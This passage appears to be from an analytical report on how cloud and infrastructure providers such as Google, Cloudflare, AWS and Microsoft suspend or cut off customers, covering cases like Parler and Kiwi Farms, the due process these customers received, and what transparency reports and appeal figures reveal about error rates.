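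Millions of people saw a screenshot that Dunnagan posted on X. He had been trying to pass an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app, so many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photos by using Google's AI tools. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind publicly promised one of them that Google would fix the problem. According to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026), Dunnagan had his account back within a day. Dunnagan said that starting a trial after a long period of inactivity had set off Google's fraud detection.

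On 30 November Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said it had nothing to do with AI use. It compared its detection systems to a bank's fraud monitoring and said they produce false positives in rare cases. It also announced that more users would be able to recover their accounts by confirming a code sent to their phone, a change that Faisal dates to 1 December. It said people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity would normally be warned first and then lose only that service.

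The phone check could help someone in Dunnagan's position show within minutes that they are not a bot. It would not have helped Railway, whose identity was never in doubt, and Google locked Ayer out again a day after he passed a phone check in 2024. The second announcement addresses the fear that spread online, but a fraud alarm can still make a customer lose their whole account, as happened to Dunnagan.

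A problem with one Google service can also spread to a customer's other Google services without a full ban. The same weekend, developer Ed Andersen wrote that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. He said the freeze then stopped his advertising income and suspended monetization of his YouTube channel. Kilpatrick contacted him directly too.

### Publicity as an informal appeal

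Automated systems suspended Railway and Dunnagan, and probably SSLMate, which received almost entirely automated emails from Google. The harder problem was then finding a person who could see the evidence and had the authority to reverse the decision. Railway reached one through its account manager. Boudih and Dunnagan reached theirs through posts that embarrassed the provider, and Ayer may have too.

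In 2016, Google locked the account of CareSet, a Google Cloud customer, after attacks linked to errors in CareSet's own set-up. CareSet's services were down for a day, and it complained that Google's message was unclear and unhelpful. Fortune (2016) reported that Google became more helpful and quickly restored access after a blog post about the lockout circulated on Twitter.

Boudih says that Balog, not publicity, saved his account. As Boudih tells it, Balog did far more than his job required, but he learned of the case because Boudih's post had reached Balog's managers. Publicity seems to work mainly by getting a complaint past the support desk to someone senior enough to act on it. It is a poor substitute for an appeal because it favours customers with a large following or a good story, whether or not they are innocent. It also requires customers to reveal publicly that they have been accused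 of fraud or abuse, which many businesses would rather keep quiet.

The cases that become public are therefore a biased sample. They overrepresent customers who can attract attention, and they probably make formal appeals look worse than they are, because a customer who gets an account back through the form in two days has little reason to write about it. Harrison's four appeals all succeeded without any wider attention, though the fix never lasted. Nash likewise warned in 2019 against drawing conclusions from forum posts, which come from a tiny share of Google's customers. Some people who say they are innocent may also be guilty, and outsiders can rarely check.

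But the bias also hides customers who never get their accounts back. One reader of Ayer's blog wrote that Google had disabled his account for about a week, restored it, and then locked him out of Google Cloud within 24 hours. He got a response only after messaging the company on X, and was still waiting for a decision when he wrote. In 2026 a customer asked *What if Gmail went down for 7+ days* on Google's developer forum, after Google suspended the customer's project because an intruder had run up AI usage on it. The customer had deleted every access key and completed the security checks, but after more than a week the project was still locked, along with an internal system the business depended on.

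## What process did customers get when the cutoff was deliberate?

A customer that a provider cuts off deliberately can usually find out the reason, unlike Harrison and SSLMate, who could not find anyone at Google who would tell them why their projects had gone down. Senior people make the decision knowing who the customer is, and they often explain it publicly. They can also warn the customer and hear its side before acting. Some providers did this, while others gave a few hours' notice or none.

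Several of these customers hosted threats of violence, and a fair procedure might have led to the same cutoff. Their cases are still informative because the provider could not blame a faulty algorithm for any failure to offer notice, an explanation or an appeal.

### Cloudflare and three websites

Cloudflare stores copies of websites' pages so that they load faster, and protects the sites from denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a site with traffic until it stops responding. A site that loses this protection still has its own servers and data, but any enemies it has can knock it offline almost at once.

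In August 2017 Cloudflare terminated the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site that had just published an article demeaning Heather Heyer, who died when a car rammed into counter-protesters in Charlottesville, Virginia. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, cited a term that let the company end any account at its sole discretion. He wrote that the tipping point was a claim by the site's operators that Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology. He did not mention any warning to them. Cloudflare also took steps to stop them from ever signing up again.

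Prince then explained why he thought his own decision was dangerous. He saw due process, not free speech, as the main principle at stake. He wrote that strong protection for speech is a very American idea, whereas almost everyone accepts that people should be able to know the rules of a system they take part in, and that decisions should be public and not arbitrary. He thought courts and legislators had the legitimacy and predictability to restrict content, but companies did not. His decision did not meet his own standard of due process, because he cited no rule against customers claiming that Cloudflare agreed with them. In an internal email reported by Fortune (2017), he called the decision "arbitrary".

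He also worried about who was really deciding whether the site stayed online. The first requests to drop the site came from hackers who wanted Cloudflare out of the way so they could attack the site. They or others like them took it down as soon as Cloudflare left, according to Business Insider's *Cloudflare CEO*.

By due process, Prince mostly means having known rules. He says little about the customer's side, such as whether Cloudflare should have asked the site to retract its claim. A retraction would have removed the stated reason for the termination, but not the anger that Prince said he and his colleagues had felt for a long time. Because no such exchange took place, it is hard to tell whether the claim or the anger mattered more.

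The forum 8chan got a few hours' notice. In August 2019 a gunman killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, and the suspect appeared to have posted a screed on 8chan just beforehand. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince announced that Cloudflare had notified the forum and would end its service at midnight. He gave fuller reasons than in 2017, and linked 8chan to earlier attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Poway, California. He said Cloudflare would not serve platforms that directly inspire tragedies and are "lawless by design". But he accepted that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law. He also pointed to no earlier statement of this rule, so 8chan may have first learned of it on the day it received notice.

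Prince did not expect the termination to achieve much. The Daily Stormer had quickly come back online through one of Cloudflare's competitors and boasted that it had more readers than ever.

By 2022 Cloudflare had decided that it should not hold this power over its security customers. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, published on 31 August, Prince and Starzak compared the company to a telephone company, which does not cut people off for saying awful things. They reported that after the two terminations, authoritarian governments tried much more often to make Cloudflare drop human rights organisations, often quoting Cloudflare's own justifications. They gave no figures, but Prince had predicted something similar in 2017. Under the policy, Cloudflare would withdraw protection from customers under sanctions and from content that is illegal in the United States, and would otherwise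 wait for legal process.

Three days later, Cloudflare made an exception and blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users had been threatening particular people. Campaigners had been pressing Cloudflare to drop the site. *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022) attributes the decision to an immediate threat to human life, which had grown over the previous 48 hours, and denies that the company acted directly because of the campaign. Cloudflare had spent two weeks reporting posts to law enforcement in several jurisdictions and thought the danger was growing faster than the legal process could respond.

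If Cloudflare judged the threat correctly, waiting for the forum's reply would have been reckless. An emergency justifies postponing a hearing, but Cloudflare's post does not mention holding one later. Initial Charge (2022) quotes a response in which the writer, apparently the forum's operator, complains of "a vague suspension notice" and no discussion. The writer asks whether the block is permanent, and whether Cloudflare would lift it if the forum removed illegal content and cooperated with the police. These are reasonable questions about any emergency measure, but Cloudflare's post sets no conditions for ending the block.

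Cloudflare also wrote that it would have been appropriate to wait for legal process before cutting off the Daily Stormer and 8chan. It in effect admitted that both customers should have had more process than they got, but it did not offer to take either back. It called for a mechanism to let infrastructure companies work quickly with legal authorities in an emergency, and noted that none existed.

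All three sites found other providers. Yen (2025), in *Cutting a Hydra's Head*, notes that Kiwi Farms stayed online on 18 November 2025, when an outage at Cloudflare disrupted X and ChatGPT for hours. Replacing a protective service is much easier than rebuilding a business whose servers and databases are all with one cloud provider, so an AWS customer usually has more to lose from a hasty cutoff than a Cloudflare customer.

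### AWS and Parler

Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, did little to moderate its users. It had been an AWS customer since June 2018 and was paying more than $300,000 a month by January 2021, according to BuzzFeed News. AWS suspended it four days after supporters of President Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) described its warnings to Parler in a court filing, *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021). On 17 November 2020 it sent Parler two examples of threatening posts and asked how Parler's policies dealt with such content. Parler replied two days later that it had passed one of them to its regular contact for investigation. Over the next seven weeks AWS sent more than 100 further examples to Parler's chief policy officer. It spoke to Parler's executives on 8 and 9 January. Parler's chief executive said there was a backlog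 of 26,000 reports, and the executives proposed to rely mainly on volunteer moderators, a plan AWS decided would not work.

The letter AWS sent Parler on 9 January, which BuzzFeed News published in full, is a good example of a statement of reasons. AWS cited 98 posts it had reported, said that Parler removed violent content too slowly, and explained why it thought volunteers could not keep up with the growing number of posts. It promised to preserve Parler's data and help the company move elsewhere. According to TechCentral, AWS relies on public content such as screenshots, not data stored on its servers, when it suspends a customer. Parler could therefore look up every example and dispute it.

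Parler had little time. The letter arrived at 5:19 p.m. on Saturday, and the suspension was due at 11:59 p.m. on Sunday, a little under 31 hours later. Parler also denied that the earlier messages were warnings. Parler's *Complaint* (2021), filed that March, describes AWS as a friendly supplier that had offered to finance Parler in September 2020 and tried to sell it more services in December. AWS forwarded a general complaint about content on 6 January 2021. Parler says AWS emailed the next day that Parler should consider the matter "resolved".

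Both companies may be describing the same messages accurately. AWS says it repeatedly told Parler that content on the site violated their agreement, but by AWS's account, its first email asked whether the posts violated Parler's own policies. A provider can forward bad posts for weeks without saying that the customer's account is at risk, and the customer may treat each one as a routine task. Parler seems to have received the first clear sign that its account was at risk in the calls of 8 and 9 January. It had a chance to respond in those calls and answered badly, but it had perhaps two days to design a moderation system that would satisfy AWS.

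#### The 30-day cure period

Parler sued on the morning of 11 January, hours after it went offline. It asked for an immediate order without first notifying AWS, but the court required it to give notice. AWS replied on 12 January. Judge Barbara Rothstein heard both sides by video on 14 January and ruled on 21 January. The court moved quickly, but the ruling still took ten days, much longer than most online businesses could comfortably be offline.

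Parler argued that it was entitled to 30 days to cure a breach. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) sets out three provisions that defeated this argument:

- Either side could terminate the agreement if the other was in material breach and had not cured the breach within 30 days of notice.
- AWS could terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend.
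- AWS had the right to suspend if it determined that the customer was in breach.

Parler relied on the first provision and did not address the second. AWS insisted that it had only suspended Parler, but Rothstein thought this made no difference, because the agreement let AWS suspend or terminate in the same circumstances. On this reading, the 30 days protected a customer only when AWS chose the slower procedure. AWS's 2026 agreement protects customers somewhat more from immediate termination, but still lets AWS suspend them at once for a material breach.

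Parler also claimed that AWS conspired with Twitter, a larger competitor, and interfered with Parler's business. Rothstein found no evidence of a conspiracy. Parler complained that AWS had not suspended Twitter over similar posts, but AWS was not yet hosting Twitter's feed and so could not suspend it.

#### Why the court refused an injunction

Parler asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have restored its service until the trial. It had to show that it was likely to win, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that both the balance of fairness and the public interest favoured the order. Judge Rothstein ruled against Parler mainly because it did not deny that content on its site broke AWS's rules. A customer that denied this would have a better case, although the suspension clause depended on what AWS itself determined.

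She made no finding on whether Parler's losses were irreparable, but noted Parler's admission that money could compensate for much of the harm. Under this reasoning, a court might refuse to restore an innocent cloud customer's service because damages would be enough, and the contract's limits on liability might then rule out most of those damages.

On the public interest, Rothstein accepted AWS's argument that forcing it to host violent content would stop it from preventing harm. She did not think it mattered that Parler was working on a better moderation system, because the violent posts would continue until the system was ready.

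The ruling did not dismiss Parler's claims. Parler's chief executive had publicly predicted less than 12 hours of downtime, but the site was offline until mid-February, when it moved to SkySilk, MyNorthwest reported. On 2 March Parler dropped its federal suit and filed a new one in a Washington state court, according to Law Street Media's *Parler Voluntarily Dismisses Federal Suit Against Amazon Web Services* (2021). It now wanted damages, including for defamation, and no longer asked AWS to host it. Amazon moved the new case to federal court the next day, and Rothstein later sent it back to the state court, after what The Chronicle described as months of moves between courts. By then it was too late for a decision about the 30 days to keep Parler online.

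### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft had already examined the Israeli military's use of its services and found no breach of its terms. Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 August that the new allegations were precise enough to need a further review, and that it had hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. It also cited its standard terms, which forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

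Late in the week before its public announcement, Microsoft told Israeli officials that the unit, known as Unit 8200, had violated its terms, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specific storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including on cybersecurity, so the cutoff was much narrower than Parler's.

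According to Microsoft's 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company also reviewed the decision with its customer, the Israeli defence ministry, and gave ministry representatives a chance to show that their use of "the disabled services" complied with the terms. This wording suggests that Microsoft had already made its decision when it offered this chance. Covington finished its work later, and its factual findings did not change.

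Neither Microsoft nor Covington looked at the data the unit had stored, out of respect for the customer's privacy, and this limited what the review could prove. They examined Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal documents, and found evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith said this supported "elements" of The Guardian's report, and thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticises the final report for not examining the data. But Microsoft would have had to read an intelligence agency's files to do so, which would alarm its other customers. The ministry would probably have had to describe secret intelligence work to a foreign company to rebut the charge fully.

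The long public review also gave the unit time to move its data. It had stored up to 8,000 terabytes in the Netherlands and hastily moved the data after The Guardian's article appeared, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. The article's sources thought the data might be going to AWS. Having weeks to copy its data would be a valuable protection for an innocent customer, but if The Guardian's account is right, the delay also allowed the surveillance archive to survive the cutoff.

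Lawfare has described the decision as evidence that private companies, and not only governments, can use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. Microsoft has since promised changes in five areas, including earlier checks on national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees who suspect misuse. It says it wants to give customers more predictability. But none of these changes gives customers a procedure for contesting a cutoff, so they will again depend on Microsoft's willingness to listen.

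### When someone else made the decision

On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, primarily because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, as WorldECR (2025) reported. Because of the sanctions, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email, Teams accounts and access to its own data. Nayara said it had fully paid for its licences and had received no notice or consultation, according to Profit's *Russia-backed Indian refiner sues Microsoft over suspended services* (2025). Microsoft declined to comment.

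Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to Microsoft on Monday 28 July. Rediff (2025) reported that Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the court heard the case. *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services* (Yadav, 2025) reports that the judge let Nayara withdraw the case because the services were back, and said Nayara could return if the problem recurred. He did not decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to act. Nayara thanked the court for its prompt intervention but overstated the result by saying that the court had disposed of the petition in Nayara's favour.

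The lawsuit may not have changed Microsoft's mind. Microsoft said it was also in discussions with the EU, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Nayara was also an unusually important customer, with about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its petrol stations. A small company under the same sanctions might have waited much longer.

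Nayara objected to what it called Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the EU's sanctions against it, S&P Global reported. It did not ask the Indian court to overturn the sanctions, which the court had no power to do. Objecting to the interpretation was sensible because it was Microsoft that had decided the sanctions required it to switch off an Indian company's email. Microsoft reversed that decision within days, while the sanctions remained in place.

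On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in Lawfare. For a business that had built a product on one of these models, an appeal to Anthropic would have been pointless, because the business had not been accused of anything and Anthropic could not have restored its access without the government's agreement. Early notice, an estimate of how long the withdrawal would last, and time to switch to another model would have helped.

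A third company can be involved when a cloud provider resells someone else's AI model. In September 2026, reports emerged that customers in China had lost access to Claude that they had bought through AWS and Microsoft. Such a customer has a contract with the cloud provider, but the closure may be due to the model's developer or a government. The cloud provider's staff could correct a mistake about who the customer is, but they probably could not change a rule the developer had set.

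A customer often has something to appeal even when the provider did not make the original decision. The provider still has to work out whether an order or a supplier's rule covers this customer, which services it has to switch off, and whether the customer may still copy its data. It can make mistakes about any of these and correct them itself. For everything else, the customer has to go to whoever made the decision, so it needs to know who that was. When a legal order makes Cloudflare restrict content, the company tries to link to the order so that people can see which law required the restriction, as Prince and Starzak explain. A cloud provider could do the same in its notice to a suspended customer, unless the law required secrecy.

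The table compares the six customers whom a provider singled out. The model withdrawal and the closures in China affected whole groups of customers at once.

| Customer and provider | Warning | Reasons | Chance to answer | Who reviewed the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Stormer, Cloudflare, 2017 | None mentioned | Public post: the site claimed Cloudflare's support | None mentioned | Prince made the decision; no review mentioned | Back online with a competitor |
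| 8chan, Cloudflare, 2019 | Hours | Public post: the forum inspired killings and was lawless by design | None mentioned | No outside review mentioned | Back online with other providers |
| Kiwi Farms, Cloudflare, 2022 | None mentioned | Public post: immediate threat to life; "vague" notice, according to the apparent operator | None, according to the apparent operator | Cloudflare alone | Still online in November 2025 |
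| Parler, AWS, 2021 | Weeks of flagged posts, then about 31 hours' notice | Detailed letter citing 98 posts | Calls on 8 and 9 January; AWS rejected Parler's plan | AWS, then a federal court, which refused an injunction | Offline for over a month |
| Israeli military unit, Microsoft, 2025 | Public review from 15 August; private notice days before the announcement | A specific term and a public explanation | Yes, apparently after the decision | A law firm hired by Microsoft | Microsoft's findings unchanged; data reportedly moved |
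| Nayara Energy, Microsoft, 2025 | None, according to Nayara | EU sanctions, according to Nayara; Microsoft declined to comment | None before the cutoff, according to Nayara | Delhi High Court took the case but did not rule on the merits | Service restored two days after the court's notice |

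## How many customers are cut off, and who counts them?

Nobody outside the large cloud providers seems to know how many customers they cut off, or how many of those cutoffs are mistakes. The Railway and SSLMate cases show that mistakes happen, but calculating how often would require a count of all suspensions. Many providers publish transparency reports, which are periodic figures on government requests, removals or account actions. One kind of report counts government requests but leaves out enforcement of the provider's own terms, which is a common complaint. Since 2024, EU law has required a second kind that is supposed to cover both.

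### Counting government requests

AWS, Microsoft and Google regularly publish figures on how often governments demand customers' data. GitHub's *2022 Transparency Report* (2023), a detailed example, lists 432 requests for user information processed that year. GitHub handed over information in 350 cases, affecting 2,363 accounts. It could tell the users in only six of those cases, because gag orders prevented this in 342 and it treated the other two as urgent. Companies report demands related to US national security only in ranges. For 2024, Anthropic reported receiving between 0 and 99.

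None of these is a count of cutoffs. A customer whose records go to the police usually keeps its servers and may never hear about the request. Railway lost its servers even though there is no sign that any government had asked Google for anything.

Government pressure can also lead to a cutoff that a provider records as enforcement of its own terms. In 2022 GitHub received six requests from Russia to remove content under Russian law, and removed nothing. But it handled six other government requests, from Australia and Russia, as violations of its terms of service, affecting 17 accounts. GitHub publishes both figures, but a provider that counted only formal legal orders would leave out those 17 accounts.

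The European Commission found that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms, according to Stieffatre, in *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. A report on social media moderation that left out enforcement of the terms would therefore miss almost all decisions. The share for cloud providers could be different, but most of their grounds for cutting customers off, such as suspected fraud or cryptocurrency mining, also come from their contracts.

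### The EU's reports and their template

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. Since 17 February 2024 it has required them to report on their content moderation at least once a year, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The early reports differed so much that the Commission introduced a standard template, and the first reports using it came out in February 2026.

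Cloud providers publish these reports. AWS's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers 2025 and links to an earlier edition for 2024. Alibaba Cloud's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA) Compliance Information* (2026) also offers two editions, and Tencent Cloud has reports for both years. Microsoft's *Report Summaries* lists 30 separate reports for 2025, including one for Azure, so Azure's figures are not combined with those for Xbox and Outlook. Cloudflare publishes figures on its abuse processes every six months, as in its *Transparency Report* for late 2024. Google reports every six months on Search, YouTube and three other services that the EU classes as very large. Google Cloud is not one of them, so it has only the lighter duty to report annually.

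Snowflake's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists the template's 11 sheets. (Snowflake stores and analyses data for businesses.) Five of the sheets matter most for cutoffs:

- orders from the authorities of EU countries;
- notices, in which outsiders report content they believe is illegal;
- action the provider took on its own initiative against illegal content;
- action it took on its own initiative against content that breaks its terms and conditions;
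- appeals, together with "recidivism", which covers the suspension of repeat offenders.

The rest cover matters such as automated tools, moderation staff and user numbers. The template therefore has a place for the figures that critics say are missing.

But the template is a poor fit for a cloud provider, because it sorts everything by type of content. The version that DuckDuckGo (2026) filled in for its VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address, has categories that include unsafe challenges and inauthentic user reviews. The category for scams and fraud has a subcategory for "impersonation or account hijacking". A cloud provider could use it for a customer whose access key has been stolen, although the words seem to describe a stolen social media profile better. Anthropic filled in the template for Claude.ai and commented in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026)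 that the format is "not always suitable" for such a service.

### Akamai's 14,000 notices

Akamai runs a large content delivery network and hosts customers' servers. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) sorts notices into the company's own categories, which suit infrastructure much better than the EU's. Akamai received 13,973 notices in the first half of 2025. The largest group (3,381) concerned services that customers had left open to attack, followed by copyright (2,945), "malicious activity" (2,932) and phishing (1,475). About three quarters of the notices concerned security or network abuse, and only 36 concerned child sexual abuse material.

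Akamai also states that it does no content moderation on its own initiative, although it handles thousands of abuse cases under its own terms. It classifies these cases by who found the problem. If an outsider reports a phishing page and Akamai restricts the customer, the action counts as a response to a notice. If Akamai's own software had found the same page, the action would count as being on its own initiative. A reader who looked only at the own-initiative figures would wrongly conclude that Akamai never acts against its customers.

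Akamai says a third-party tool sorts incoming notices and sends each one to the customer responsible, who can contest it within a period that depends on the type of abuse. If the customer doesn't reply, the tool can automatically restrict the customer's network access. Akamai's staff handle child abuse material, trademarks and some copyright cases themselves. But Akamai leaves out the figures a customer would most want to know: how many customers contested a notice, how many succeeded, and how many lost access because they didn't answer. This last group could include innocent people who missed the email, as Boudih nearly did at AWS.

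Akamai reports that 402 EU cases went through its "internal handling system", but it gives no outcomes for them. It is unclear whether these cases were complaints, which would make them something like appeals, or notices about its caching service. Akamai says in its introduction that the system handles complaints, but in the section with the figure it says that the system processes notices.

### What the reports leave out

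The DSA's reports cover activity in the EU, so a wrongly suspended customer in Chicago or Sydney may not appear in any public figures. The reports also cover content moderation, and many cloud suspensions have little to do with content. Customers are suspended for unpaid bills, stolen credit cards and cryptocurrency mining, for example. A provider could reasonably leave all of these cases out, even though they are among the most common grounds for a cutoff. Another provider could count the fraud cases under the template's fraud category, and its figures would look much worse even if both providers had acted the same way.

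Smaller hosts interpret the duty differently. The French internet company Free left the moderation sections out of its 2024 report, saying it does no moderation. Advanced Hosting says in its *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026) that it does not monitor its customers' content and depends on outside reports. A few paragraphs later, it says that it uses algorithms to detect content that may violate its policies and that people review what is flagged. The second passage may refer to a narrower service, but the company doesn't explain.

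The reports are also hard to add together because they cover different periods. AWS's report covers all of 2025, while Snowflake's starts on 17 February. Akamai labels its report 2025 but covers only January to June. Alibaba Cloud's earlier report runs to 16 February 2025 and its later one starts on 1 January, so both cover roughly the first seven weeks of the year. GlobalConnect (2026), a Nordic network company, gives the same publication date, 28 February 2026, for its current and previous reports.

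Even a complete count of suspended accounts would be a poor measure of the harm. Railway, with all its users, would count as one account, and so would a spammer who had just signed up with a stolen card. A provider that followed AWS's policy of blocking a single server where possible might record more actions than one that shut down whole accounts, while doing much less damage. Useful figures would have to separate warnings, partial blocks and full suspensions, and show roughly how long each lasted.

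### Companies that count bans and appeals

A few technology companies publish more than the law requires. For years, GitHub has reported on the restrictions it imposes and the accounts it reinstates. It cites the Santa Clara Principles, voluntary norms for content moderation, as a model. Figures from late 2025 in GitHub's *Transparency Center* show 8,829 hidden accounts, 182 restricted accounts and 30,371 disabled projects. GitHub has since added data for all of 2025 and redesigned its charts of restrictions, appeals and reinstatements, according to its *Developer policy update*.

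GitHub can hide an account, which lets the user keep working but hides the content from others, or restrict it, which locks the user out but leaves shared projects available. This distinction is helpful for infrastructure because other people's software may depend on a suspended developer's code, much as Railway's customers depended on Railway.

The figures also have a large gap because GitHub leaves spam, phishing and malware out of its abuse-related reinstatements, according to its *Appeals and other reinstatements*. Automated systems probably make more decisions on these grounds than on any others, and a developer whose security research looks like malware would not be counted. GitHub does include restrictions due to US trade sanctions. It reinstates some of these users after they return from a trip to a sanctioned region, or when it finds that it flagged them in error.

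Anthropic publishes simpler figures every six months: how many accounts it banned from its AI models, how many appeals there were, and how many bans it overturned. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. The table also includes the three earlier periods, with percentages calculated from the rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans | Source |
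|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% | Anthropic, February 2025 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% | Anthropic, August 2025 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% | Anthropic, January 2026 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% | Anthropic, July 2026 |

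Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned accounts faster, its reviewers may have become more generous, or it may have reversed one large faulty batch of bans. It is impossible to tell which from the totals. The totals also combine people who chat with Claude for free with businesses that have built products on it, for which a ban is much more like being cut off by a cloud provider.

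Anthropic may also have changed what it counts as a ban. In August 2025 it described its enforcement as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026 the description also covered its consumer and commercial terms and its list of supported countries. This might explain part of the rise in bans in late 2025, but not the much larger rise in 2026, because the wording then stayed the same.

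Even so, cloud customers can't get figures this good about most providers. These figures show that Anthropic grants some appeals and that it gave tens of thousands of people their accounts back in early 2026. Google Cloud's customers have only the company's assurance that such mistakes are "extremely rare".

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to online platforms in the EU over two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30% covers only appealed decisions, which are a small and unusual share of all moderation decisions, so it can't be used as the platforms' overall error rate.

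Let *a* be the share of all decisions that users appeal, *r* the share of appealed decisions that were wrong, and *u* the share of unappealed decisions that were wrong. The error rate for all decisions, *e*, is then:

e = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Suppose for now that platforms always decide appeals correctly, so that *r* is 30%. To estimate *a*, we need the total number of decisions. The European Commission keeps a public database in which platforms file a statement of reasons for each decision, and in May 2026 its *Statements of Reasons* page showed about 3.3 billion entries for the previous six months. At that pace, platforms would make about 13.3 billion decisions in two years, and the 165 million appeals would be about 1.2% of them. This estimate is rough because the pace may have changed and the two sources may not cover exactly the same decisions.

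With these numbers, the formula gives *e* ≈ 0.4% + 0.99 × *u*. Platforms were wrong about 0.4% of the time if every unappealed decision was right, and about 5.3% of the time if 5% of the unappealed decisions were wrong. The error rate would be 30% only if users left mistakes unappealed exactly as often as correct decisions. The result depends almost entirely on *u*, and appeal figures contain no information about it. To find *u*, someone would have to re-review a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody contested.

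For a cloud provider, *u* could be high or low. A spammer who loses a server will probably open another account instead of appealing, which would make the unappealed suspensions mostly correct. But some innocent customers can't appeal. Google disabled the address Ayer had to write from, and Boudih's verification form expired before he could use it. Others may move to a competitor because opening a new account is quicker than appealing.

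The assumption that platforms decide appeals correctly is also doubtful, and reinstatement figures can mislead in either direction. GitHub often reinstates users because they have removed the offending content and promised not to repeat the violation, which doesn't mean the original decision was wrong. Its copyright figures, however, understate how many projects return. In 2022 it took down 25,501 projects and counted only 114 as reinstated, but many of the others were back online because their owners had removed the disputed part.

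A company that rejects an appeal may also be wrong, since it is judging its own decision. Some users in the EU can take a dispute with a platform to an outside body. Maynard reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that these bodies decided 7,770 disputes with very large platforms in the second half of 2025, 85.5% of them against the platform. Stieffatre reports that in the first half of that year, outside bodies overturned 52% of decisions in a set of more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Neither figure is an error rate, because very few people take a dispute this far, and those who do may have the strongest cases. A platform that sends no evidence is also likely to lose, whether or not it was right.

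These outside bodies mostly deal with social media. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers suspended accounts, but only on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube.

Reversal rates are no better for ranking companies. By Maynard's count, in late 2025 the fashion retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users contested, Amazon 67.1% and YouTube 9.6%. SHEIN's high rate may mean that it makes many bad decisions, or that it restores listings once sellers correct them. YouTube's low rate could reflect few mistakes or a reluctance to admit them. YouTube also suspended users about 1.5 million times for repeatedly filing baseless complaints, which suggests that it either receives a great many of them or is unusually strict. Google Search logged 17.8 million complaints but gave no outcomes, so its reversal rate can't be calculated.

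The approval rate for appeals depends on which appeals are counted in the total. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, also gives figures for appeals by users on its *Appeals by Reporters* page. It approved 3,488, rejected 3,935 and classed another 865 as duplicates. It calculates an approval rate of 42%, which would be 47% without the duplicates.

### "Extremely rare" mistakes

Very large platforms must also report the precision, recall and accuracy of their automated systems. Precision is the share of flagged items that actually break the rules, and it comes closest to what a suspended customer wants to know. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking items that the system finds. Accuracy is the share of all items, flagged or not, that it classifies correctly.

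According to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), Facebook reported 100% accuracy, 96% precision and 52% recall for late 2025. Its system therefore missed about half of the content it was meant to catch, and about 4% of what it flagged was flagged wrongly. Its accuracy was still almost perfect because nearly everything people post is harmless and the system correctly leaves it alone. YouTube's accuracy was 99%, but its precision for users' content was about 86%, so roughly one in seven flagged items was flagged wrongly.

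The same arithmetic could apply to Google Cloud's assurance. Imagine a provider with a million projects, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its software flags 900 of the abusive projects and 300 innocent ones. Only 0.03% of the innocent projects are affected, so the provider could fairly call mistakes extremely rare. But 300 of the 1,200 suspensions, or a quarter, are mistakes. Staff reviewing an appeal should consider the second figure, because everyone who appeals has already been flagged. Google's actual figures could be much better or worse.

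### How far to trust the figures

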